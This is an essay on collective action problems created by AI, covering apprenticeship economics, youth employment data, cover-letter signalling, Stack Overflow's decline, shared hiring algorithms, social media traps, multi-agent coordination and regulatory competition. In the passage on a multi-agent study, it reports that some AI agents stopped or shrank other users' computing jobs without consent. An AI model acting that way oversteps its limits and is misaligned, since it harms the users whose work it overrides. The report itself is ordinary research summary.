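Training can also break down without poaching. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models one senior training one junior, and finds that AI has two opposite effects on training. It raises the floor, the level of knowledge below which a junior adds nothing that AI can't already do. Rayo said in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". AI may also raise the ceiling, the amount a fully trained junior can produce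 with its help.

The result depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which the current version of *Training in the Age of AI* defines as the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant e (about 2.72), training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI may end it altogether.

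A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. The junior works unpaid and can leave at any time to earn whatever their knowledge allows. A junior who had learned everything would leave, so the senior teaches slowly enough that staying to learn the rest always pays at least as well as leaving. Let *G* be a graduate's yearly output and *r* the discount rate. A junior with *t* years of training left may know at most enough to produce *G* × e^(−*rt*) a year.

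The senior keeps this output until the junior graduates. Over a training of *T* years, it is worth *T* × *G* × e^(−*rT*) in today's money. A longer training gives the senior more years of output, but the junior has to start with less knowledge. The best length for the senior is *T* = 1/*r*, at which the junior starts by producing *G*/e a year.

AI does not damage this arrangement if its floor is below *G*/e. If the floor is higher, the junior must start at the floor, which leaves less knowledge to trade for work. The table uses a discount rate of 10 percent.

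| Situation | Graduate's yearly output | AI floor | Ratio | Years of training | Value of the junior's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | None | None | 10 | $736,000 |
| AI does simple tasks | $200,000 | $50,000 | 4 | 10 | $736,000 |
| AI does harder tasks | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 | 6.9 | $693,000 |
| AI does most tasks | $200,000 | $150,000 | 1.3 | 2.9 | $432,000 |
| AI does most tasks and helps experts | $450,000 | $150,000 | 3 | 10 | $1,655,000 |

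Suppose teaching and supporting a junior costs $500,000 over the whole period. Training is then unprofitable only in the fourth row. In the third row, training is still profitable even though the ratio is below e, so a ratio below e is a warning but doesn't mean training must collapse. In the last row, AI does as much of the junior's old work as in the fourth, yet training is worth more than twice what it was before AI.

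The senior and the junior in the fourth row would both gain if they could agree that the junior would pay later, but the junior can't make a binding promise to do so. This problem between two people would exist even if there were only one law firm. It becomes a problem among employers because other firms also need the graduates, and a firm that stops training juniors does not count the loss to the firms that would later have hired them.

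### Whom beginners learn from

What beginners learn in entry-level jobs may matter as well as the number of those jobs. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which each beginner works beside one expert, acquires that expert's skill and later passes it on. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning that people can't write it down and have to learn it by working with someone who has it.

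If each leading expert needs ten beginners, 100 people will have learned a leading expert's methods after two generations. If machines take over some of the routine work and each leading expert needs only six, that number falls to 36. The other beginners may all find jobs, but with less skilled experts, so they learn less and later have less to teach. Output rises at first, because machines do the routine tasks better, and then grows more slowly. Ide finds that this can leave current and future generations worse off in total, even if entry-level employment never falls.

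Beginners would pay to work with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skill, so they can't accept a wage below zero. The best experts therefore have more applicants than places, and they ignore part of the benefit to people who would later learn from the beginners they train.

In the same model, automation could increase the number of beginners hired if it also saves the expert's time, because the expert may then take on more projects. Two projects with six beginners each would employ twelve, more than the original ten, and good methods would spread faster than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than this kind of expansion, but adds that hardly anyone has tracked where the displaced beginners go. There are anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

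### When the training problem disappears

AI might make beginners cheaper to train. If an AI tutor cut the training cost in the two-employer example from $90,000 to $55,000, the net cost would fall to $45,000, and it would again be in each employer's own interest to train beginners.

Employers could also change what beginners do. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm in which AI covers the routine work, so that only the hardest tasks still turn a junior into an expert. To keep training juniors, the firm has to give them some of these tasks without help and accept worse results in the meantime. Its clients can see the drop in quality, and a competitor can avoid that drop by hiring the workers away once they are trained.

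Finally, AI might replace experienced people too. If a trained worker in the example brought in only $60,000 more than their pay, instead of $100,000, training at a net cost of $80,000 would not be worthwhile even for the two employers together. The training externality would disappear, but workers would be much worse off. This outcome is plausible. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that expert judges compared the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with that of human professionals on 220 workplace tasks, from a benchmark whose tasks take about seven hours on average. The judges preferred the model's work or called it a tie 83 percent of the time. However, whether training is worthwhile depends on the value of work such as running a client's case for a year, which is different from doing a set task well.

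### Young workers in the United States

Most of the evidence is about whether employers are hiring fewer beginners because of AI, which is a separate question from whether employers would all gain by hiring more.

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the American payroll company ADP. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and divides them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

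Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). The same calculation gave 15 percent a year earlier. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10 percent, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent. The 19 percent measures the gap between young people's employment in more and less exposed jobs, not the share of young people who lost their jobs.

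Employers adjusted by hiring less. Young people became less likely to leave or lose their jobs over the period, and this rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The decline in employment was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Young workers' employment showed no such pattern where people mostly use AI to help with a task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this distinction from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude, and they consider the pattern their most direct evidence on how AI might be causing the gap.

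In Becker's theory of training, beginners accept lower wages when their work is worth less, but the study found no obvious relationship between young workers' starting pay and AI exposure. Starting pay for older hires rose modestly faster in exposed jobs, as one would expect if employers were competing for people other firms had trained. Both findings have other possible explanations. The data cover only base salary, and AI may have made experienced staff more useful.

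### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Several other things happened at about the same time as ChatGPT's release.

The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards, interviewed in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, emphasises that the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in spring 2022, and says the labour market peaked about three months later. When many people are looking for work, an employer can demand three years of experience for a job that used to require none. Edwards thinks that a weak labour market "would explain almost everything going on with young people", and that AI may explain some of it for some of them.

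Higher interest rates are a good explanation of why young people do worse than older ones, but they don't by themselves explain why young people in jobs exposed to AI do worse than young people elsewhere. Rates would have to hurt exposed occupations more, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that on average they hurt them less, since rates matter most in trades like construction. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. But the study's measure of interest-rate sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and may miss how the latest increases affected office work.

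The next table shows how adjusting for other occupational differences changes the gap between the most and the least exposed fifth of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. It uses a sample of firms that goes back to 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
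| All three | 8.0, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Graduates' jobs may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is nearer the truth. Alternatively, AI may be best at the formal knowledge that universities teach, and adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. In their other sample, of firms followed since 2021, the lower end is 6 points and not statistically significant.

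Another possible explanation is that employers over-hired in exposed occupations during the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, and the remaining 17 came afterwards. Leaving out technology firms makes the gap only slightly smaller, which counts against over-hiring in that one industry as the explanation.

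The gap may also be smaller outside ADP's customers, who include more large firms and more exposed jobs than the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) but different ones for schools, hospitals and government. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference. Until someone explains the rest, the 19 percent figure is better evidence about young office workers at established firms than about young Americans in general.

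### Results from other studies and countries

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (November 2026) describes the evidence as contested. It lists studies that find falling employment or hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI in the United States and Sweden. But it also cites 2026 studies by Fairlie and Wu and by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which find either no distinct decline in junior hiring since language models arrived or no higher unemployment. Lambert and Schindler, whom it also cites, find that the apparent effect of AI is considerably weaker once they account for remote work.

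Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. They suspect the difference comes from the data sets. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and measured seniority by job title, whereas the payroll records contain workers' ages. Payroll records have an advantage here, because a graduate's first job may have a title that sounds senior, and an employer may advertise a job it has little intention of filling. However, the payroll records cover only one company's customers.

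In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had weakened more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible drop in overall headcount. Both can be true if employers hire fewer newcomers while existing staff stay longer, or if they hire newcomers on temporary contracts instead. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), also reports a slowdown in young people's employment. It concludes that research can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest.

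Surveys of employers differ too. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed by the Banque de France expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. But in a survey of the whole euro area, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. This doesn't show that AI creates the jobs, because growing firms may have more money to spend on AI.

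Young people's job prospects in Canada have worsened sharply, but AI does not appear to be the main reason. A November 2026 Statistics Canada study, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. It also found that hiring of young people had declined in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slump in youth hiring rather than an effect of AI.

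Earlier Canadian work supports the same conclusion. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49. But it was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree, although AI is expected to threaten graduates' work first. According to CSLS (2026), a Canadian research centre, unemployment had passed 20 percent by mid-2026 among 15- to 19-year-olds, few of whom work as programmers or analysts.

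Yet weak hiring, rather than a rise in job losses, accounts for more than 89 percent of the increase in Canadian youth unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern in AI-exposed American jobs, so a shortage of new hires is not in itself a sign of AI. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than those from less exposed ones, so AI may be adding to a decline that has other main causes.

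### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Company announcements are weaker evidence than any of these studies. Amazon and Salesforce have both cited AI as a reason for layoffs, and the payments company Block did so in February 2026. Edwards points out that a company may at once hope to manage with fewer people because of AI, have hired too many during the pandemic and want to be leaner in uncertain times. It then mentions AI in the press release because shareholders reward that reason most. Edwards adds that "the company itself might not know" which reason was decisive. DG Trésor likewise says that some firms use AI as a cover for redundancies made for other reasons.

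Such announcements can also understate AI's effect, because a company that never advertises a graduate job has nothing to announce. Most of the gap in the American payroll data comes from jobs that were never advertised.

The distinction matters for collective action as well as for counting job losses. A firm that over-hired in 2021 and dismisses people in 2026 is correcting its own mistake, and would do so even if it had no rivals. But crediting AI for such layoffs could become a problem among firms if investors value companies less when they report no AI savings. Each manager would then have a reason to announce some, whether or not AI produced them.

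### How to recognise over-automation

Even if AI caused the whole 19 percent gap, employers might not be automating too much, because the savings could exceed the beginners' losses. The lost-sales model from the previous section makes a more specific prediction. Three signs would support the model, though each is harder to interpret than it seems.

The first is falling profits alongside mass layoffs. But in the example with seven employers, profits were still slightly higher after excessive automation than before any automation, so an economist who compared only those two points might miss the problem. The sign to look for is profits that rise with the first wave of automation and fall with the next, across a whole industry and without another obvious cause.

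The second is low income replacement, on which the lost sales depend. Edwards says the average spell of unemployment lasts less than three months and that failing to find a good first job won't condemn anyone to a worse life. But Ide cites research finding that people who enter a weak labour market suffer lasting effects on their earnings and skills. Beginners who were never hired also have no former wage to compare with, so economists would have to follow today's graduates for years and compare them with similar people who graduated earlier.

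The third sign is a larger effect in industries with many small employers, where each employer bears a smaller share of the sales lost when it automates. But the training externality could produce the same pattern, since a trained worker in such an industry has more rival employers to move to. Data on experienced workers might help separate the two explanations. Employers who bear only part of the lost sales have a reason to automate any job too far, whereas poaching affects only the jobs in which people learn. So far, no comparable gap has appeared among older American workers, which fits the training explanation better than the lost-sales explanation but fits ordinary displacement of beginners just as well.

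Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not test for over-automation, and their data would make such a test difficult. ADP's records show jobs and pay but not profits, the firms are anonymous, and few have under ten employees. The economists who proposed the lost-sales model think displacement is still too small and slow to test the model. Economists could test the training externality sooner, by checking whether beginner hiring has fallen most in occupations where trained people change employers most often.

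## How individually sensible use of AI can leave users worse off

Someone applying for an entry-level job has good reason to let AI write the cover letter, because doing so saves an evening's work and the letter may read better. But if every applicant does this, a good letter no longer helps the employer find a good applicant. Like developers and employers, users can harm one another through sensible choices. Often, though, some users lose while others gain, in which case they have no shared reason to behave differently.

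### Applications that no longer mark out good applicants

An employer can learn about an applicant's ability from a tailored application even if the job involves no writing. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that a task can reveal ability when it takes able people less effort than others. Suppose a tailored application raises a programmer's expected earnings by $20. A capable programmer quickly sees what the job needs and writes the application in $10 worth of time, while a weaker one would need $30 worth. Only the capable programmer sends one, so a tailored application is a sign of ability. If AI reduces the time needed to $1 worth for both, both send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart. The capable programmer can't fix this by writing without AI, because the employer can't see the difference.

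Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for one-off jobs with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to see how long the applicant had spent on it. Before language models were widely used, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a programmer's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, on a site where bids ran from $30 to $250. Better tailored proposals took more effort, and programmers who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job.

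Afterwards, employers would pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the programmer would finish the work. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better tailored ones tended to take less effort.

Language models also changed how productive programmers were and which jobs employers posted. To isolate the loss of the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and removed the written proposals from it:

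| Outcome | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of programmers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Programmers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | Up by less than 1% |
| Programmers and employers together | −1% |

Able programmers lose the most. Employers come out about even, because they hire weaker programmers but pay them less. These effects are simulated and may overstate the damage. The simulated employers see only an applicant's price and profile, and the profile explained about 3 percent of the differences in ability, whereas a real employer could also give applicants a short test.

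Since the least able programmers gain, no agreement to stop using AI would suit every applicant. The loss of the signal is therefore an externality that does a small net harm, not a collective action problem in the strict sense. Applicants also used to spend hours on proposals that mostly failed, and the 4 percent loss already accounts for the time they now save.

### Questions that nobody else can read

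For years programmers asked for help on Stack Overflow, a website where anyone could post questions and read the answers. A programmer who asks an AI model instead gets help in seconds, but the answer stays in a private chat. Suppose asking in public costs a programmer $40 in waiting time and saves later readers $100 in total. The programmer gets little of that $100, so it makes sense to ask the AI. But if all programmers do this, they each lose more from the missing answers than they save in waiting time, unless the AI can supply those answers itself.

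Early studies found that ChatGPT moderately reduced posting on Stack Overflow. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared the site with similar ones in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. It estimated that ChatGPT had reduced weekly posts by 16 percent. A later estimate, cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), was a 25 percent fall within six months of ChatGPT's release.

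Since then the flow of questions has almost stopped. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts of Stack Overflow questions leave out deleted ones and vary with the date of the query. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gave a count for July 2026 that had fallen to 1,175 by late October.

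The number of questions had already nearly halved before ChatGPT was released, and many programmers blame that drop on moderators who closed questions quickly and treated beginners harshly. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the earlier decline by projecting forward the trend from the two years before ChatGPT. By November 2025, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80 percent below that projection. Questions generally fell furthest for languages that already had the most of them, and so had given AI models the most to learn from.

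Easy questions declined first. In a sample of 54,600 questions about the language Python, the share that Han and colleagues rated as basic fell from about 33 to 7 percent, while the advanced share rose from 15 to 54 percent. But people also seem to share difficult knowledge in public less often. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025.

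Evidence that was more encouraging is also out of date. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research by Sharma and Li, who found that questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent after ChatGPT's release, or about 1,672 a month. Their data ended in 2023, and the site now gets fewer than 1,672 questions a month in total.

People who might answer questions in online communities are leaving too. A University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

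Stack Overflow disputes that the knowledge is disappearing. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company says 64 percent of developers it surveyed visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also report asking harder questions and checking AI answers there. It has opened a test version of a site where AI agents can share and verify solutions. If that works, it could restore some of what private chats have removed from public view.

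Programmers benefit now from quick answers, but later programmers may be worse off, especially those who use new tools that nobody has discussed in public. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) describes a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who work on their own problems also add a little to everyone's general knowledge. When AI agents solve those problems, people no longer have a reason to do the work, so they stop adding to that knowledge. If people cut back their effort enough, more accurate AI can leave them worse off, because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the AI's help.

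Researchers still have to measure how much people cut back, and they would also need to know how useful the missing questions would have been. Another easy Python question adds almost nothing to an archive of millions, and models may be able to learn new tools from manuals and code. So Stack Overflow's decline has the structure of a collective action problem, but the size of the fall in questions doesn't show that programmers as a group are worse off.

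### One screening tool for many employers

An algorithm may read the letters that job applicants write with AI. If many employers use the same algorithm, it makes the same mistakes about an applicant at each one. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop across a region. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can also hurt employers, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

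An example with invented figures shows how. Two employers each hire one person from a large pool that contains one outstanding candidate. Each employer's recruiters recognise that candidate half the time, and the two teams make their mistakes independently. An algorithm recognises the candidate 70 percent of the time, but if it misses the candidate for one employer, it does so for the other as well. Chance decides which employer picks first. The table gives each employer's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, with A's first:

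| | B uses recruiters | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses recruiters** | 37.5%, 37.5% | 32.5%, 52.5% |
| **A uses the algorithm** | 52.5%, 32.5% | 35%, 35% |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it. Both then do slightly worse than if they had kept their recruiters, because at least one of two independent teams recognises the candidate 75 percent of the time, while the algorithm they now share does so 70 percent of the time.

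The loss in this prisoner's dilemma is small, and critics argue that this is typical. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), monoculture can reduce total welfare only modestly if employers choose rationally whether to adopt the shared tool. In its simulations, employers did best when they all used one tool that pooled the estimates of many models, and worst when they all used a single ordinary model. This suggests that employers lose by discarding independent opinions, and that they could share a tool without loss if it preserved those opinions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results improve greatly when employers consider how others will use the same ranking instead of just following it. For instance,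 an employer that expects its rivals to pursue the top-ranked candidates might look further down the list.

#### Rejected everywhere

The best data on real applicants come from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all. Applicants played short online games, and a model for each job either recommended them or did not. Employers were unlikely to further consider anyone the model did not recommend.

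On average, the models rejected 41.8 percent of applications. Of the people who applied to four jobs, 10 percent were rejected for all of them, compared with the roughly 3 percent expected if each decision were independent and every job had the average rejection rate. Of those who applied to ten jobs, 4 percent were rejected for all of them, compared with roughly 0.02 percent under the same assumptions. Bommasani and colleagues did a more careful calculation with the actual rejection rates and also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce.

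These people were suitable for some jobs. When the vendor ran about 940 applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. To be 99.9 percent sure of at least one recommendation, though, an applicant would need to apply for about 25 jobs of the sort that similar people apply for, instead of the 10 that would be enough if decisions were independent.

Some of this agreement between models may be legitimate. If one applicant is better at a type of work than another, independent employers will also tend to prefer that applicant. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to large American companies and the rejections looked independent. But those researchers had designed the applicants to be equally appealing, which removes a main reason for employers to agree. The comparison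 therefore can't show how much of the repeated rejection comes from sharing a vendor.

The models clearly harm the applicants they keep rejecting, who did not choose the tool. Other applicants get the jobs instead, and employers save the cost of reading thousands of applications. We can't tell whether employers lose by missing good candidates, because the data don't include how well the rejected applicants would have done. The data also don't cover language models, which now do some of this screening. So far the prisoner's dilemma among employers is a theoretical result, whereas the harm to applicants has been measured.

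Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that their argument extends beyond hiring, to hit songs and new businesses that a shared tool overlooks. Writing could also become more uniform. A novelist who takes a model's best idea for a plot may write a better book, but if thousands of novelists take similar ideas, readers have less variety to choose from and each book stands out less. The problem could get worse over time, since models trained on the output of earlier models can become less varied and less accurate. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) presents a theoretical model of this process, in which it makes sense for each person to use AI, but wide use may make the AI worse for all of them.

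### Products that people would rather nobody had

A student may use an app every day and still wish it did not exist, because not using it while everyone else does would be worse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call this a product market trap and test for it with TikTok and Instagram among American college students. The usual way to value an app is to ask how much a user would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. Both apps made students better off by that measure, but worse off once the researchers also counted the harm to people who don't use them.

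Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026), three of the same researchers, report that in a sample of more than 1,000 students, the average student would pay to have the platforms removed from campus. They also report that fear of missing out was a key reason for using them. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, a Becker Friedman Institute summary of the research, reports that students with no account would pay $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram.

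The summary also reports that users value TikTok 33 percent more when their peers are on it. This matters for the remedy, because it means that about three quarters of the value to a user would remain if the peers left. In the following example, which is invented except for that ratio, using the app is worth $40 to a student if others use it and $30 if they don't, and other people's use costs the student $60 either way:

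| | Others use the app | Nobody else does |
|---|---|---|
| **The student uses it** | −$20 | $30 |
| **The student does not** | −$60 | $0 |

In both columns, the student does better by using the app, yet everyone would prefer $0 to −$20. On these figures the trap is a prisoner's dilemma, so students who agreed to quit together would drift back. If the app were worthless when nobody else used it, the agreement could hold without enforcement. Social media is a well-supported case of a collective action problem among users, at least for the average student, though some students enjoy the apps enough that a ban would leave them worse off.

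The experiments did not test AI products, but AI could create a similar trap where people use it to get ahead of one another. If a teacher gives top marks to the best tenth of essays, a student whose classmates use AI may feel obliged to use it too, and when everyone does, nobody's rank improves. Students would still save time, which many want, but they might also learn less, which some would regret. To test for a trap, researchers could ask students how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a term while their classmates kept using it, and how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for the whole class to give it up.

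### When every user has a separate agent

People increasingly use AI through agents that act for them, and those agents meet other people's agents. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied what happens when the agents have to share something scarce. They compared a single agent serving all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send one another messages. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, across four simulated settings:

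- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want their code merged before a deadline, but there is time for only some of it.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which must move routine appointments to fit them in.
- Groups of 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a particular request.

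The single agent did better in all four. In the group bookings it honoured the particular request about twice as often as the teams did. The table gives the results for two Claude models in the other settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome for the computing budget and the code, and as the percentage of urgent patients seen on time, with the displaced patient rebooked, for the clinic:

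| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In these failures, many agents did too little, whereas overfishing comes from taking too much. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, which fits the idea that no agent treated setting priorities as its job. Some OpenAI and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, four to seven times per run on average, but runs where this happened usually scored higher.

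Timing caused much of the trouble in the group bookings. Users' requests almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed before reading them. Paliskara and colleagues reran bookings that Opus 5 teams had got wrong. The teams honoured the request in 45.5 percent of plain reruns, and in 73.1 percent when a rule blocked payment until the agent had read its messages.

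In the clinic, better instructions alone raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the single agent's. The researchers told every agent on the team to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. The single agent did not get these instructions, so the result doesn't show that teams are better.

Such remedies would not solve a prisoner's dilemma, because they don't change each user's interests. Showing that these users have a collective action problem would require finding that each does better with a separate agent whatever the others choose, which the study did not test. Its results are better evidence of poor coordination, which a shared procedure or a team leader can often fix. Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be neither when strangers' agents meet outside a study.

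The size of the gap also depends on the setup. In the clinic it was small for three of the five models when each patient gave all the information in one call, and Opus 5 teams did better when their agents could not message one another. The researchers built scarcity into every scenario and used Claude models to judge whether agents had consent or made things up, without checking those judgments against human ones.

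Agents can also fail to coordinate because they are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which groups of nine agents could complete eight jobs only if at least six agents asked for one resource and at least two for another. Each agent saw a random number, which was either the same for the whole group or different for each member. In one set of 24 groups, 160 and 158 of the 216 agents chose the first resource in the two versions, almost the same number. But with different numbers, the choices varied more within each group, and nine groups completed all eight jobs.

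## Why regulators act late and undercut one another

A rule that binds every company could prevent many of these harms, because no company would fall behind its competitors by obeying it. But the people who write and enforce rules also face incentives and constraints. Ministers want investment and jobs before the next election. Agency heads have limited budgets, and courts can overrule them if they go beyond the duties the law assigns them. Each may act sensibly and still fail to address a serious harm.

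### Two governments, strict or lax

In this example, which uses invented figures, two jurisdictions compete for AI investment worth 10 a year in total. If their rules are equally strict, each gets 5. If only one has lax rules, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Lax rules also cause harm worth 2 to the residents of the jurisdiction that has them. The first number in each cell is for jurisdiction A.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
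|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **A is lax** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

Lax rules leave A better off by 1 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 3, although each would get 5 if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when no official is corrupt or careless.

The incentive to go lax disappears if the harm at home is large enough. With a harm of 4, A would get 4 by going lax against a strict B, but 5 by staying strict. Against a lax B, it would get 1 by going lax and 2 by staying strict. A government gains from lax rules only if the investment they attract (3 in this example) outweighs the harm at home. But if half of that harm of 4 falls on the other jurisdiction, each government counts only 2 of it, so both go lax again and get 1 each. Competition between governments is therefore most dangerous for harms that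 cross borders, such as an AI agent attacking computers in another country.

How far governments undercut one another depends largely on how many companies would really move to avoid strict rules. Companies know this better than governments do, and they have reason to exaggerate it. Governments may also fear losing military or political power to a rival. That fear makes strict rules harder to accept, because a subsidy can make up for a lost data centre, but there may be no remedy for a rival's lead in weapons or espionage.

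### When strict rules spread

Sometimes competition raises standards instead. Suppose a company sells in one strict market and one lax market. Following the strict rules adds 4 to its costs in each market, and maintaining two versions of its product adds 6. Selling the strict version in both markets therefore adds 8, while selling a different version in each adds 10, so the company sells the strict version in both. People in the lax market get protection that their government didn't require. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels effect, because it has often spread the rules of the European Union (EU). In 2018, for instance, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new data protection law to its customers worldwide.

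If a second version costs only 1, the company pays 5 for two versions and keeps the lax one for the lax market. If it earns less than 4 in the strict market before compliance costs, it leaves. A rule about how developers train or test a model is likely to spread, since few can afford to train a separate model for one region. A labelling rule is easier to confine to one region, and a company can also delay releasing its product there. Meta and other companies have warned that the EU's approach risks cutting Europe off from the latest services, according to *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

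A developer's incentive to relocate also depends on what triggers the law. The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, covers systems sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a developer can't escape it by moving its offices to Texas. If the law covered only companies based in the EU, they would have a stronger reason to leave.

### Rules that arrive after the technology

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to the original draft.

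A law like this needs several more steps before it changes what companies do. Standards bodies turn general duties, such as making a system accurate, into requirements that engineers can check. National governments appoint authorities, which approve the organisations that will inspect some of the products. Companies want to see the standards before they redesign anything. Each group waits for the one before it, so one late step delays every later one.

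The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for screening job applicants, will now start more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed them. A developer that released a model every 73 days, the gap between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, would release 33 models in that time. Legislators could write vaguer rules that go out of date more slowly, but these would leave even more for the standards bodies to work out.

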